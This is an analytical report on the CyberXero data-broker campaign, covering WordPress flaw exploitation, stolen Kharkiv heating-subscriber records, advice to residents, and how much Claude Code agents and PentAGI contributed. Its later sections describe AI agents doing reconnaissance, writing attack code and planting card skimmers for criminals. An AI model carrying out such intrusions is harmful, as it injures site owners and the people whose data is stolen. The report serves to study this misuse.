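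Wordfence recorded the first suspicious probing for wp2shell at 23:29 UTC on the day of the patch, and the first clear attempt at SQL injection 13 minutes later. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, from the RSOC security center at the University of Texas at Austin, puts the gap between the patch and the first attack at about an hour and a half.

The first attempts came after ninety minutes, but they may not have been break-ins. Wordfence thought researchers could have sent some of the early requests. On 20 July, *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (Ullrich, 2026) reported that the attempts reaching the SANS Internet Storm Center's decoy servers only tested whether a site was vulnerable. But by then working attack code was circulating, and Wiz saw attackers planting web shells. According to UT Austin RSOC, the security company watchTowr counted more than 100 rogue administrator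 accounts on its decoys. F5 Labs reports that within days CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added both flaws to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to use. Owners who updated on the first evening were probably in time, but waiting until the following week was a serious risk.

The timing was very different for Support Board. If INCIBE's date for the fix is right, it had been available for about a year before INCIBE published the flaw. Even then, owners had little reason to hurry. INCIBE marked the flaw as not exploited, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-4815* (2026) shows that CISA knew of no attacks either. Exploit Intel also lists a forecast that put the chance of exploitation at 0.24%, lower than for about 85% of the flaws in the same system, so an administrator who patched in order of such forecasts would have left Support Board until near the end. SOCRadar's report seems to be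 the first public account of anyone exploiting the flaw.

### What the numbers from one run mean

CyberXero's software reached the admin panels of about 9.1% of the 4,708 targets. This rate is surprisingly high compared with under 2% in the WP-SHELLSTORM case and under 0.3% for the operator CloudSEK described.

The most likely explanation is that CyberXero had already narrowed the list. If the scanner first picked out sites that appeared to run vulnerable software, 4,708 is the size of a shortlist, and the 9.1% can't be used to estimate what share of all WordPress sites is open to attack. "Access" may also have had a loose meaning. The Hacker News describes the access as confirmed by the run itself, so the count may come from the broker's own software, which could have overstated it. Koudal writes that CyberXero "got into" the panels, but was working from the same report.

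The 32 web shells went up in 61 seconds, or about one every 1.9 seconds. At most 32 of the 429 panels, about 7.5%, received a shell in that time. The number could be lower because an intruder can put several shells on one site.

At the same pace, CyberXero could have planted 429 shells in under 14 minutes, so lack of time doesn't explain the lower number of shells. Some sites may have blocked the installation of new plugins. The broker may have wanted shells only on the more valuable sites, or planted others outside the 61 seconds. The remaining sites are still at risk, because a broker can sell a working administrator account even without a shell.

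No total for the whole campaign is public. CyberXero was active from at least July to October and could have made many runs of this size, but SOCRadar may have chosen to publish the most impressive one. Multiplying 429 by a guessed number of runs could also count some sites more than once, since a broker might rescan the same list whenever a new flaw appeared.

The date of the run is missing too. If it was in the week after the wp2shell patch, many of the 429 owners were only a few days late in installing it. If it was in September, CyberXero was either finding sites that had gone unpatched for two months or getting in another way, such as through weak passwords.

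### Payment data and victims outside Ukraine

The automated campaign sought payment data as well as access. Many online shops leave card payments to a payment company and never store the full card number, so a hacked shop doesn't necessarily have card numbers to steal. Its database may still hold customers' names, addresses and orders.

A thief can steal card details by planting a skimmer, code that copies them as customers type them in at the checkout. Wordfence's *Rogue WordPress Plugin Conceals Multi-Tiered Credit Card Skimmers in Fake PNG Files* (2025) describes one that posed as a plugin and hid its code in files that looked like images. Each copy had a different, harmless-sounding name, such as "license-user-kit", and randomly generated names inside the code. A search for one known copy could therefore miss the others.

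CyberXero could have installed a skimmer the same way it installed its web shells, but the public accounts don't mention one. They also don't say how many cards were stolen or what data, if any, the broker copied from the 429 sites. The 628,000 records came from the four Ukrainian organizations, so they don't show what the owners or customers of these other sites lost. CyberXero seems to have sought payment data, but may or may not have obtained any.

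Even less is public about the break-ins in Poland, China and the Netherlands. The Hacker News describes them as confirmed in a single sentence, without giving the number of victims, their names, their industries or the dates. The break-ins were probably part of the automated campaign, since the manual one concentrated on Ukraine, but it is unclear whether any of them are among the 429.

It is also unclear whether the country names refer to where the victims are based or where their servers are, since a company may rent a server in the Netherlands without doing business there. The list doesn't rule out victims in other countries, such as Germany or Brazil, because SOCRadar may have confirmed only the cases it could check. The locations of the 429 sites are not public.

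### How quickly sites update

For the owner of a small site, such as a baker, it matters much more whether the site has the fix before a scanner reaches it than how quickly the web shells are planted afterward. The campaign planted 32 in a minute, but the baker wouldn't notice a break-in that took an hour, either.

WordPress handled wp2shell unusually well because it forced the update on affected sites. The update didn't reach all of them. The University of Michigan's *Update WordPress to address security vulnerabilities* explains that automatic updates depend on a site's hosting and settings. Still, five days after the patch, the security consultant Daniel Card looked at about 3,500 WordPress sites and estimated that fewer than 15% were vulnerable, according to Сизов (2026) in *Хакери використовують помилки WordPress, ставлячи під загрозу мільйони вебсайтів* ("Hackers exploit WordPress bugs,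 putting millions of websites at risk").

The same article applies Card's percentage to every WordPress site to get about 90 million vulnerable sites. That is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because it projects "fewer than 15%" of a small sample onto a very uncertain total. Firewalls also protected some of the sites that lacked the update. But even a hundredth of that number would have been far more than CyberXero needed for a run of 4,708.

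A different problem for large organizations is that they may run many WordPress sites and forget some of them. Wiz found that 60% of organizations using WordPress had at least one vulnerable copy when the flaws became public, and 25% had one reachable from the internet, according to CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week*.

Plugin updates can lag much further behind. Burst Statistics, a plugin for measuring visits, released a fix for a serious flaw on 12 May 2026. Daily Security Review's *Burst Statistics CVE-2026-8181 Draws 7,400 Attacks in 24 Hours* reports that two days later, Wordfence estimated that about 115,000 of the 200,000 sites using the plugin still lacked the fix, and attackers made 7,400 attempts in 24 hours. The estimate is rough because it treats each download of the new version as one updated site. The comparison with wp2shell is also loose because the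 Burst Statistics count came after two days and the wp2shell count after five. But the gap between 57% of sites unpatched for Burst Statistics and less than 15% for wp2shell is large enough to suggest that forcing the wp2shell update helped a great deal.

In June the WordPress project introduced a temporary 24-hour delay before sites automatically install new plugin and theme releases (*Protect The Shire*, 2026). The delay presumably gives reviewers time to catch a faulty or malicious release before it spreads. But attackers can study a fix as soon as it is out, and wp2shell showed that they may start probing the same evening.

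Firewall companies can act faster than site owners, especially with advance warning. WordPress told Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, about wp2shell before the release. Cloudflare had blocking rules running at 17:03 UTC on 17 July, more than six hours before Wordfence saw its first probe, and the rules covered free customers (Molteni, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities*). Wordfence also protected its paying customers that day, but scheduled the same rule for free users on 16 August, after its standard 30-day delay. A site that relied on the free version of Wordfence and missed the forced update had neither the rule nor the update during the first weeks of CyberXero's known activity.

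In the interview *Aaron D Campbell on Navigating WordPress Security in the AI Era* (Wrigley, 2026), Aaron Campbell, who once led the WordPress security team, argues that AI has increased the speed, scale and complexity of attacks. He now works for a company that sells malware detection, but the wp2shell timeline is consistent with his claim about speed. It is unclear how much AI contributed to CyberXero's own pace, because ordinary scripts can also plant a file every two seconds.

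Scale may matter more in the Support Board case, where the fix was more than a year old. Few attackers would search by hand for sites running an outdated version of one chat plugin. But adding one more test to a scanner that already visits thousands of sites takes little extra work, so obscure flaws become worth trying. Even careful owners can miss these updates. Koudal warns that paid add-ons often update outside WordPress's own directory and may not appear in the owner's list of updates.

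## Establishing the harm to Ukrainian organizations and residents

Most of the stolen Ukrainian records appear to come from the heating provider in Kharkiv, the only one of the four organizations that the public accounts describe. The Hacker News lists it as a target without calling it one of the four, but Пушкар and Дунаев both say that about 564,000 of the leaked entries relate to its subscribers.

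The other three organizations may not be utilities, since the automated campaign could have hit a Ukrainian online shop. The evidence therefore does not establish that the broker stole from four energy companies. The "sensitive data from energy infrastructure" that Paganini mentions could be just the heating provider's customer database.

| Organizations | What SOCRadar reported | Records | Known contents |
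|---|---|---|---|
| Kharkiv heating provider | Data theft | 564,073 subscriber entries and 213,340 login entries | Dates and IP addresses in the login entries |
| Three unnamed organizations | Data theft | About 64,000 in all, by subtraction | Not public |
| Seven energy and utility companies | Reconnaissance only | None | None |

The total of 64,000 is too low if SOCRadar removed duplicates from the Kharkiv list before calculating it. One of the three organizations may account for nearly all of that total.

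A small share of the records could still account for much of the harm. Losing a few thousand medical files or scanned passports would be worse than losing a much longer list of heating customers. Nobody outside SOCRadar can rule out this possibility without knowing what the three organizations do.

No public report seems to list the fields in the subscriber entries. A heating company normally needs a customer's name, address and account number to send a bill, and it often holds a phone number and the amount owed. The stolen entries probably contain some of this, but they may hold little more than account numbers and addresses.

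The age of the data is not public either. Many Kharkiv residents have left the city or moved within it since the full-scale invasion began in February 2022, so a list from this summer would be much more useful to a criminal than one from 2021, which would contain many outdated addresses.

### Why subscriber entries are not a count of people

Пушкар's headline turns the 628,000 records into 628,000 Ukrainians. The Hacker News is more careful and writes of records "tied to Ukrainian individuals".

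A heating company usually keeps one account per home, so a family of four may appear once, under the name of whoever signed the contract, and a landlord with three apartments may appear three times. The database may also include businesses, closed accounts and people who have died.

Kharkiv had about 1.4 million inhabitants before the invasion, or roughly 2.5 for each of the 564,073 entries. That is close to the size of a typical household, so the list may well cover most homes in the city. If so, it probably names somewhat fewer than 564,073 people, but over a million could live or have lived at the listed addresses. Both estimates are rough, and examining the table could change them considerably.

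The number of login entries is an even less reliable count of people. If the entries come from customers' online accounts, a customer who checks the bill once a month produces twelve a year, so about 18,000 such customers would produce the whole log in one year. The entries could also include logins by employees or failed attempts by strangers.

### Scouted companies and the heating supply

Reconnaissance like CyberXero's against the seven other energy and utility companies can involve listing a company's websites, finding its public login pages, identifying its software and collecting staff email addresses. A company wouldn't notice much of this, and none of it takes customer data. It is still a useful warning, and the seven companies would want to know exactly what the broker had learned about them. It seems unclear from the public accounts whether SOCRadar told them.

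The Hacker News describes the Ukrainian campaign as "deep reconnaissance and manual exploitation". Exploitation means using a flaw to get in, but the description covers the whole campaign, including the heating provider, so it doesn't show that CyberXero broke into any of the seven.

Readers could easily confuse a more recent attack with CyberXero's intrusions. On 2 December, DTEK Kyiv Electricity Networks confirmed a cyberattack on its website, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*. The company belongs to DTEK, the energy group that some Ukrainian outlets had recognized in SOCRadar's description of a scouted company. The intruders replaced the homepage with propaganda and a link to the Telegram channel of Matryoshka 424, a pro-Russian hacktivist alliance active since 2024. They wanted people to see the attack, whereas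 CyberXero had worked quietly. Nothing published suggests that the broker sold them access.

No published account appears to report that CyberXero reached any company's industrial controls or interrupted anyone's heating. A subscriber database is normally part of the billing and customer service systems. Separate equipment runs the boilers, pumps and valves, so an intruder who can read the customer list can't necessarily send commands to that equipment.

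The distance between the two depends on how the company built its network. The security company Dragos found that, in the January 2024 attack on the heating supplier in Lviv, the intruders had sent false commands to heating controllers. More than 600 apartment buildings went without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos also found that the supplier had not properly separated the controllers from the rest of its network, and that the intruders had probably got in through a router about nine months earlier.

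Because of that delay, an autumn without incident in Kharkiv doesn't prove that the heating controls are safe. The provider would need to check whether the intruder left a way back in and whether any billing system can reach the controllers. SOCRadar could help by saying whether the folder contained network diagrams, controller addresses or passwords for engineers' accounts. So far the published evidence points only to data theft.

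Kharkiv did lose heating this autumn, but Russian strikes were the cause. In November the city was restoring heat to homes after strikes on two combined heat and power plants, according to Гнатюк (2026) in *У Харкові відновлюють теплопостачання після ударів по ТЕЦ-5 і ТЕЦ-3* ("Kharkiv restores heating after strikes on CHP-5 and CHP-3"). By then, Russian attacks had damaged every such plant and every thermal power station in the region, as Гнатюк and Токар (2026) report in *Усі ТЕЦ і ТЕС на Харківщині пошкоджені* ("All heat and power plants in Kharkiv region damaged"). Anyone attributing a heating outage in Kharkiv to CyberXero would first need to rule out damage from the strikes.

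### Fraud over utility bills

Nobody has publicly traced a fraud to the CyberXero data, but scammers in Ukraine already use utility bills as bait. Around September 2026, the Kharkiv news site Харків Новини Онлайн carried a warning, *Шахраї розсилають електронні листи* ("Scammers are sending emails"), about fake electricity bills sent by email and messaging apps in the name of the Energy Ministry. The bills link to a site that asks for personal and bank details, or to a malicious file.

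Those scammers didn't need a stolen list, since almost everyone pays for electricity. But a list would make the same fraud more convincing, because a message with the customer's correct name, address and account number, and perhaps the exact debt, would look like something only the heating company could send. Scammers could also use the list to choose targets, such as customers with large debts who might fear being cut off.

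The war makes such a message more believable. A resident whose building has been cold for three days may pay quickly if a text message promises reconnection. Official information can also be hard to reach when residents need it most. In December, hackers defaced a DTEK website that Kyiv residents relied on to cope with long power outages.

Criminals also impersonate energy companies to attack organizations. CERT-UA, the government's computer emergency response team, warned that a group it calls UAC-0050 was sending state bodies malicious emails disguised as messages from DTEK Energo, according to *Хакери атакують держустанови через фейкові листи від ДТЕК* ("Hackers attack state institutions through fake letters from DTEK"), in the technology magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. The group needed only a familiar company name. A forged invoice containing real account data from an institution that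 buys heat could be much harder to spot.

### Names, addresses and the war

A list that links names to home addresses could help someone find a particular person. In a city about 30 kilometers from the Russian border, that person might be an army officer, a judge, or a relative of either. No source reports that anyone has used the CyberXero records this way.

Russian-aligned spies collect local records in this part of the country. In November, the security company ESET reported that a group it calls Gorbag steals documents and passwords from Ukrainian organizations, especially those near the front line and the Russian border. *Russia-linked cyber spies target Ukraine's war crimes investigations, military aid routes* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the known targets were law enforcement and judicial bodies, and another quarter were local government, mostly city councils. ESET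 thought the group might want to follow war crimes investigations and efforts to identify Russian agents and collaborators. Its targets also suggested an interest in damage from Russian strikes.

None of this involves heating subscribers. City councils' damage reports have obvious military value, while a list of half a million households is mostly useful to someone who already has a name and wants an address. Russian intelligence may also be able to get the same addresses elsewhere, such as from older leaks, in which case the CyberXero copy would add little. The risk is probably very small for most residents and more serious for a few.

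The login entries could reveal where customers are now, which an address list can't. An IP address usually shows the country a person connected from and often the approximate city. If the log also identifies the account, regular logins from Poland suggest that the customer has left Kharkiv and that the apartment may be empty. This would be hard for a burglar to use, but a scammer could easily write a message about "your unoccupied apartment".

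### What officials have said

Дунаев noted on 13 October that there had been no official statement. Ukrainian news coverage since then doesn't appear to contain one from the heating provider or the authorities.

CERT-UA, its parent agency the State Special Communications Service, the cyber police and the parliamentary human rights commissioner all publish through their own channels, and the press may overlook a short notice there. The provider may also have written to its customers directly. A resident who wants a definite answer would need to check with these authorities.

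Utilities do sometimes confirm attacks in wartime. DTEK Kyiv Electricity Networks confirmed the attack on its website the same day, but didn't give technical details or say whether the intruders had taken customer data. It had little choice but to confirm the attack, because every visitor to the website could see the propaganda. A company doesn't face that pressure when intruders steal data without leaving anything for visitors to see.

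### What Ukrainian law required

Ukraine's main personal data law, passed in 2010, requires companies to protect the personal data they hold against unlawful access, and the accompanying rules require a plan for responding to such access. Unlike European Union law, the Ukrainian law has no general requirement that companies report a leak to the regulator within 72 hours or warn the people affected.

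In November 2024, parliament approved at first reading bill No. 8153, which would replace the 2010 law with stricter, European-style duties. Whether the provider had to notify its subscribers in October 2026 depends on whether that reform had taken effect by then. Under the 2010 law, the provider could have hidden the theft from its subscribers without breaking a notification rule, though it could still have broken the law by protecting the data badly.

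Under the old rules, the human rights commissioner supervises compliance and can inspect a company and order it to fix problems. The penalties are small. If poor protection leads to unlawful access, the responsible official faces a fine of up to 17,000 hryvnias, or roughly $400.

Ukraine's 2017 cybersecurity law separately requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to CERT-UA without delay. The main heating supplier of a large city very likely counts as critical infrastructure. These reports don't have to be public, so the provider could have told CERT-UA everything in October, or even before SOCRadar published, without its subscribers knowing.

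### What residents can do

Kharkiv residents can protect themselves without waiting for confirmation, because the useful precautions take little effort and also work against unrelated scams. The most important is to stop treating correct personal details as proof that a message is genuine. Someone who receives a demand for a heating debt should ignore the link and go directly to the company's website or app, or call the number on an old paper bill. The company doesn't need a card's PIN, its security code or a confirmation code from the bank to tell a customer what they owe.

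Residents can ask the city's 1562 dispatch service about outages and repairs at any hour. Its phone lines are often overloaded when the heating season starts, so *Не чекай на лінії* ("Don't wait on the line"), a November notice on Харків Новини Онлайн, encourages residents to use the app. The dispatchers probably don't know whose data CyberXero took, but they are a better source on heating problems than an unexpected text message.

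Anyone with an online account at the heating company should change the password there and anywhere else they have used it. The public reports don't say that CyberXero obtained customers' passwords, but the broker did copy login records, and changing a password takes two minutes.

Residents also have good reason to be suspicious of any website or Telegram bot that offers to check whether they are in the leak. Nobody seems to have published the data, so a stranger's service probably can't look anyone up, and it may exist only to collect the names and phone numbers people type in.

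Under the 2010 law, a customer can ask a company in writing, free of charge, what data, if any, it holds about them. The company normally has 30 days to answer. It makes sense to ask in the same letter whether an intruder copied the customer's record, and when. If the company doesn't reply or answers evasively, the customer can complain to the human rights commissioner or go to court. The commissioner would find it hard to ignore several hundred complaints about the same company, though a single complaint may achieve little.

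Anyone who has entered card details on a fake payment page should call the bank first, because the bank may still be able to block the card or stop the transfer. They should then report the fraud to the cyber police and keep the message, the page's address and the payment receipt. If the scammer knew an account number or a debt that only the heating company should have known, they should tell the police, because this could be the first public sign that someone is using the stolen records.

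## Deciding how much of the work the AI did

Claude Code's 51 specialized agents had roles ranging from scanning to the work that follows a break-in, according to The Hacker News. The broker had separately linked PentAGI to Cobalt Strike through a model provider's interface.

This describes what the broker set the AI up to do. Nobody has published the session logs, so it is harder to establish how much of the work the AI did. But the known facts make some answers more likely than others, and researchers have studied AI's part in several similar cases.

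### What a specialized agent is

In Claude Code, a specialized agent is mostly a text file containing the agent's name, a description of the tasks it is for, its instructions and a list of the tools it may use. A software company might set up one agent to look for security mistakes in code and another to write documentation. When a task fits an agent's description, the main session can pass it to that agent, which works on it separately and returns a result. All the agents can run on the same language model.

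This division helps because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and the output of one large scan can use up much of that limit. A specialized agent can read the output and return only the few lines that matter.

The number 51 is therefore a count of roles, and it doesn't show how many agents ran at the same time. Claude Code can run several at once, and the broker may well have used it that way.

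The broker may not have written the 51 files either. In August, Cyber Security News (2026) described Pentest Agent Suite, a free package of 50 specialized security agents for Claude Code and six other coding tools. An attacker could therefore get about as many agents from a single download, though there is no evidence that CyberXero used this package, and the similar number may be a coincidence.

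The number of agents in an AI hacking system is a poor guide to what they can achieve, though journalists have begun to put such counts in headlines, as in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). Cisco's threat research group, Talos, examined a toolkit called Hephaestus that had little more than a dozen agent roles. Its operators used it for months in several campaigns, and it could go from reconnaissance to lasting access without human help. Talos also read the plans of a Turkish-speaking criminal who wanted four AI workers to solve problems, do research, develop and write in parallel, but found no evidence that this system ever worked.

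### PentAGI and the missing model names

PentAGI is a ready-made system that a developer called VXControl released in early 2025. The user names a target. OODA Loop's *PentAGI* explains that one agent receives the goal and coordinates three specialists, including a researcher that gathers information. Cyber Security News' *PentAGI* lists more than 20 existing security tools that the system can run, such as Nmap, which finds the services a machine exposes to the network. The AI chooses the tool, which does the scanning, and then interprets the result.

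Cobalt Strike can produce standard malware without any AI, so linking it to PentAGI may have added little. The link would have been more useful if PentAGI adapted the malware to a particular victim or chose the next command on a hacked machine. The Hacker News doesn't identify any victim that CyberXero reached by using the two tools together. It calls the group's uses of Claude Code and PentAGI independent, so there is no reason to assume that Claude Code directed PentAGI.

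The public accounts don't name the Claude model on the workstation or the provider behind PentAGI. The cases in Anthropic's September misuse report mostly involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and attackers had not used the newer Fable and Mythos models in harmful cyber operations, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic зірвала масштабну російську кібершпигунську кампанію проти України* (2026) ("Anthropic disrupted a large-scale Russian cyber-espionage campaign against Ukraine"). But those are the cases Anthropic found by August, and they may not include CyberXero.

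The choice of model may matter less than one would expect. ReversingLabs' *Why the smartest LLMs are not-so-smart pen testers* describes a benchmark in which the company Ridge Security ran 96 tests of eight models against deliberately vulnerable systems. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 63% coverage at $217 per run. Gemini 3 Flash reached 52% for about $5.42, a fortieth of the price. Ridge concluded that results depend far more on the system around the model than on the model. Ridge builds such a system, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and the choice of model still made a difference, since the best one reached 77%. Even so, the results suggest that a broker with a well-organized set-up could have managed with a cheap model.

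### Five questions for each stage

An intrusion involves very different kinds of work, so a single percentage for the AI's share would mean little. It is more useful to ask, for each stage, who chose the target, who wrote the tool, who ran it, who corrected the errors, and whether an ordinary script could have done the same.

How much of the work AI did often varies within a single case. Talos studied a French-speaking operator who had AI turn public research on a flaw called React2Shell into a system for stealing passwords and source code. A conventional program then did the high-volume scanning. The AI's main contribution was writing the software.

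The question about errors is easy to overlook. In another of Talos's cases, a bulk emailer left nearly all the programming and server administration to an AI, sometimes with instructions as short as "u do it". The AI built the platform, but it needed the emailer, who understood email well enough to notice impossible delivery statistics and kept sending it back to find the cause. A substantial share of the sessions went into fixing problems that the AI's own changes had caused.

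Finding AI on an attacker's machine doesn't show that it took part in the attack. The Turkish-speaking criminal also used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with 582 miners connected at the peak. AI was present throughout the criminal's servers, but the conversations Talos recovered were about administration and other development work, and nothing in them directly linked the AI to the mining tools.

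Attackers could automate some of their work before they had agents. According to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, the older programs could not reason or adapt. One scanned for open services, another checked for known flaws, and a third ran prepared attacks. In 2023, language models could suggest the next step, but a person still typed the commands. Agents began running commands themselves in 2024 and 2025, and teams of specialized agents followed. The older programs are enough for repeating one known test on thousands of sites, but an agent is more useful when the results are unexpected and somebody has to work out what to try next.

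### Applying the questions to CyberXero

| Stage | AI's part, as reported | Could a script do it? | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated campaign: finding sites | Agents set up for scanning | Yes | Whether an agent chose any targets |
| Automated campaign: breaking in | Agents set up to combine flaws | Yes, with working attack code | Who wrote and corrected the code |
| Automated campaign: planting web shells | No specific role reported | Yes | Whether an agent started or supervised the run |
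| Ukrainian campaign: choosing companies | Claude Code helped find targets, in one Ukrainian account; SOCRadar calls the campaign "curated" | Only in part | The broker's instructions |
| Ukrainian campaign: reconnaissance | Agents set up for it | It could collect information but not interpret much of it | What the agents found and whether the broker used it |
| Ukrainian campaign: breaking in | SOCRadar calls the campaign "manual" | Depends on the flaw | The flaws, and who ran the commands |
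| Ukrainian campaign: copying records | Agents set up for work after a break-in | Yes, once somebody had found the database | Which tool copied the records |
| Preparing malware | PentAGI linked to Cobalt Strike | Yes, for standard malware | Whether it reached a victim |

A script could have done every stage of the automated campaign, and the reported speed suggests that one did. CyberXero planted a web shell about every two seconds. An agent that worked on one site at a time and waited for a model's answer at each step would have struggled to keep that pace. Several agents working in parallel could have managed it, but a script would have been simpler and cheaper. Claude Code may have written that script, or started it and sorted the results afterward.

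The broker didn't need AI to invent an attack on the wp2shell flaws, because working code was circulating within days of the patch. Hardly anyone seems to have been attacking the Support Board flaw, so there may have been no ready-made code to copy. If the broker asked Claude Code to turn a short public advisory into a working attack, the AI saved real effort, but The Hacker News doesn't explain where the attack code came from.

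AI may have contributed more to the Ukrainian campaign, even though SOCRadar calls the work manual. Reconnaissance of a utility involves reading its websites, documents, staff lists and technical details, then deciding what matters. A script can download all this but can't identify a forgotten supplier portal as more promising than the main website. A language model can often make that kind of judgment, and it can read hundreds of pages while the broker does something else. A capable person could do the same work, but much more slowly.

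### A small operator doing a team's work

Some readers will conclude that AI let one person, or very few people, do what used to take a team. The agents did most of the jobs that a criminal group might divide among its members, which would help explain how the broker ran two campaigns at once.

This reading has good precedents. In the case OALABS investigated, a novice broke into 14 companies with Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. ZN.ua reports that the AI did most of the work, including reconnaissance, writing attack code and collecting data. The espionage group linked to Midnight Blizzard left even more to the AI. According to h.ua's *Anthropic* (2026), the human operator stepped in mostly to fine-tune Claude Code's skills, which are reusable sets of instructions. That account is based on Anthropic's own records, which should be good evidence of what its model did, though outsiders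 can't check them.

AI can also make up for missing skills. Hassan Nejad, who investigated GREYVIBE, told SecurityWeek that the group uses generative AI to "punch above its weight". *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports a warning from the security company CrowdStrike that low-skilled hackers will probably become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. CrowdStrike sells protection against such hackers, but the OALABS case shows that some novices have already become this dangerous.

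### A faster version of an old business

The competing view is that AI sped up mass scanning, which criminals had automated long before. CyberXero's best-documented operation targeted thousands of websites using known flaws and weak passwords, and nothing in the published results required a language model.

Other attackers have used AI in this limited way. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* describes a group that took a public demonstration of a flaw in a WordPress file-upload plugin and used generative AI to extend it for large automated scans. Other people had found the flaw and written the first version of the code. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that hackers are becoming more comfortable adding AI to their existing workflows.

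This reading doesn't fit the Ukrainian campaign well, because mass scanning can't account for the selective reconnaissance. The first reading depends on the assumption that the broker couldn't have run both campaigns without AI, but nobody knows what this person could do before using it. A skilled intruder with good scripts can leave a scan running overnight and spend the day studying a heating company. SOCRadar's earliest evidence dates from July 2026, when the broker may already have been using AI, so there is no earlier period to compare.

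### What attackers' own prompts show

The Talos study, published in August 2026, is useful because it draws on what attackers typed. Its researchers collected prompt logs and related files from machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had exposed the files by accident.

Talos calls the sample "a significant corpus" but doesn't give the number of logs or attackers. It chose its examples to show the range of what it had found. These examples can show what is possible, but not how many criminals use AI well or what proportion of them succeed.

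Talos concluded that the attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI adds. Novices could produce malicious tools that worked, but they struggled to improve or repair them. One novice, who seemed to already control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, had an AI write software to flood websites with traffic. The AI wrote the basic functions, but the novice understood so little of the code that they had to ask the AI for help with every fault. Experts got much more out of the same kind of AI tools, including automated searches for flaws that nobody had yet reported.

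The logs also show that a lot of AI activity can produce very little. A Portuguese-speaking operator, who sometimes had to ask how to run the code the AI had written, let it issue more than 500 commands over 64 sessions. One attack tried around 1.9 million passwords, and none worked. In two long sessions for a Chinese-speaking operator, the AI performed more than 4,200 actions. It found recordings from live cameras that were open to anyone who knew where to look, but it failed to take over a server. The number of commands in CyberXero's logs would therefore be a poor measure of how much the agents achieved.

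The OALABS novice breached 14 companies, which seems to contradict Talos's finding of limited results. The two findings are easier to reconcile if programming and running an intrusion are treated as separate skills. Talos rated the React2Shell operator as a novice-to-intermediate programmer but an intermediate operator, somebody who could run an intrusion but not write all the software for it. AI is good at writing the missing software. CyberXero may have a similar profile. The broker could run a Cobalt Strike server and keep eight machines working together, which suggests some operational skill, but there is no public assessment of the broker's own programming.

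### The price of an AI-assisted attack

The closest case with a known price is a card theft that Gambit Security investigated in September 2026. The thief had left the attack servers exposed, and the targets included online shops, as in CyberXero's automated campaign, but nothing published links the two cases.

InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026) ("Hacker used AI agents to steal data from more than 600,000 bank cards") gives Gambit's figures. Between 10 and 15 September, the thief attacked up to 100 companies and broke into at least 27. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, helped find flaws, gain access and plant code that copied card details during payment. Gambit confirmed this code on 19 sites and linked more than 100 others to the campaign. The thief obtained more than 600,000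 card records, about 488,000 of them from American cardholders.

Gambit estimated that the AI cost $3.13 to $79.31 per company. Even if all 100 attacks had cost the maximum, the total would have been $7,931, or less than $300 for each of the 27 companies breached. The estimate may not include servers, preparation or the thief's time, so the whole operation may have cost considerably more. But the AI cost little compared with what a criminal could hope to earn from hundreds of thousands of cards.

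Based on the same prices, CyberXero might have used a script for the first pass and kept the agents for the most promising sites. A full agent attack on each of the 4,708 targets would have cost almost $15,000 for one run, even at Gambit's lowest figure, while a script can check them all for almost nothing. The calculation is rough, because a quick check by an agent would cost less than a full attack. The broker might also not have been paying for the agents. Axios reports that some of the attackers in the Talos study appeared to be using companies' hacked AI accounts.

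### Why the success rates don't measure the AI

It is tempting to compare these cases by their success rates.

| Case | Targets | Successes | What counted as success | AI's known part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberXero's reported run | 4,708 | 429 (9.1%) | Access to an admin panel | Unclear for this run |
| React2Shell operator, Talos | 9,180 | 54 (0.6%) | Files or data collected | Helped write the tools |
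| Cryptocurrency miner, Talos | More than 8,800 | 68 (0.8%) | Login to a file-sharing program | No direct link to the attack tools |
| Card thief, Gambit | Up to 100 | At least 27 (27% or more) | A breached company | Helped find flaws, break in and plant code |

The miner had a slightly higher success rate than the React2Shell operator, although Talos could connect only the latter's tools to AI. The miner guessed passwords on file-sharing programs, while the React2Shell operator attacked a flaw in web software, so the comparison shows how much the success rate depends on the target list and the weakness, not that AI is useless.

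Gambit's 27% is much higher than CyberXero's 9.1%, but the two rates aren't comparable either. A company may have many websites, and breaking into one may be enough to count the whole company as breached. Gambit's thief may also have tried each company several times in different ways, while CyberXero's software may have tested each site once. Directly measuring what the AI added would require a similar group of targets that the same person attacked without AI, and neither case includes one.

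The strongest evidence that AI did much of the work is therefore still the logs from individual cases, which show an agent choosing steps and carrying them out. OALABS had such logs for the novice it studied. SOCRadar has CyberXero's logs. The published accounts mention them and describe the agents' roles, but don't go through a full session.

Until SOCRadar publishes more, the second reading fits the automated campaign better. CyberXero could probably have run it without AI, though perhaps later and with more programming. The first reading is plausible for the operation as a whole, because agents could have freed the broker to study Ukrainian utilities while the scans continued, and may have done much of that research themselves. No public evidence shows the agents doing anything a skilled intruder couldn't have done with more time. A log showing that an agent found its own way from a utility's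 website to its subscriber database would be good reason to raise this estimate of the AI's share of the work. The estimate would be too high if most of the 51 agents never ran.

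## Judging what the model provider could have stopped

Anthropic can act against criminal users of Claude Code by refusing them accounts, training the model to turn down harmful requests, monitoring use over time, banning accounts, warning victims, and restricting access to its strongest models. Nearly all of these measures depend on the users' requests reaching Anthropic. If CyberXero had connected Claude Code to another company's model, Anthropic could have done very little.

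As of early December 2026, Anthropic appears not to have commented publicly on CyberXero. Nobody seems to have reported that it banned the broker's accounts or warned the victims, though it may have done both privately. The Hacker News described the campaign as ongoing on 12 October, so any earlier ban probably hadn't ended it.

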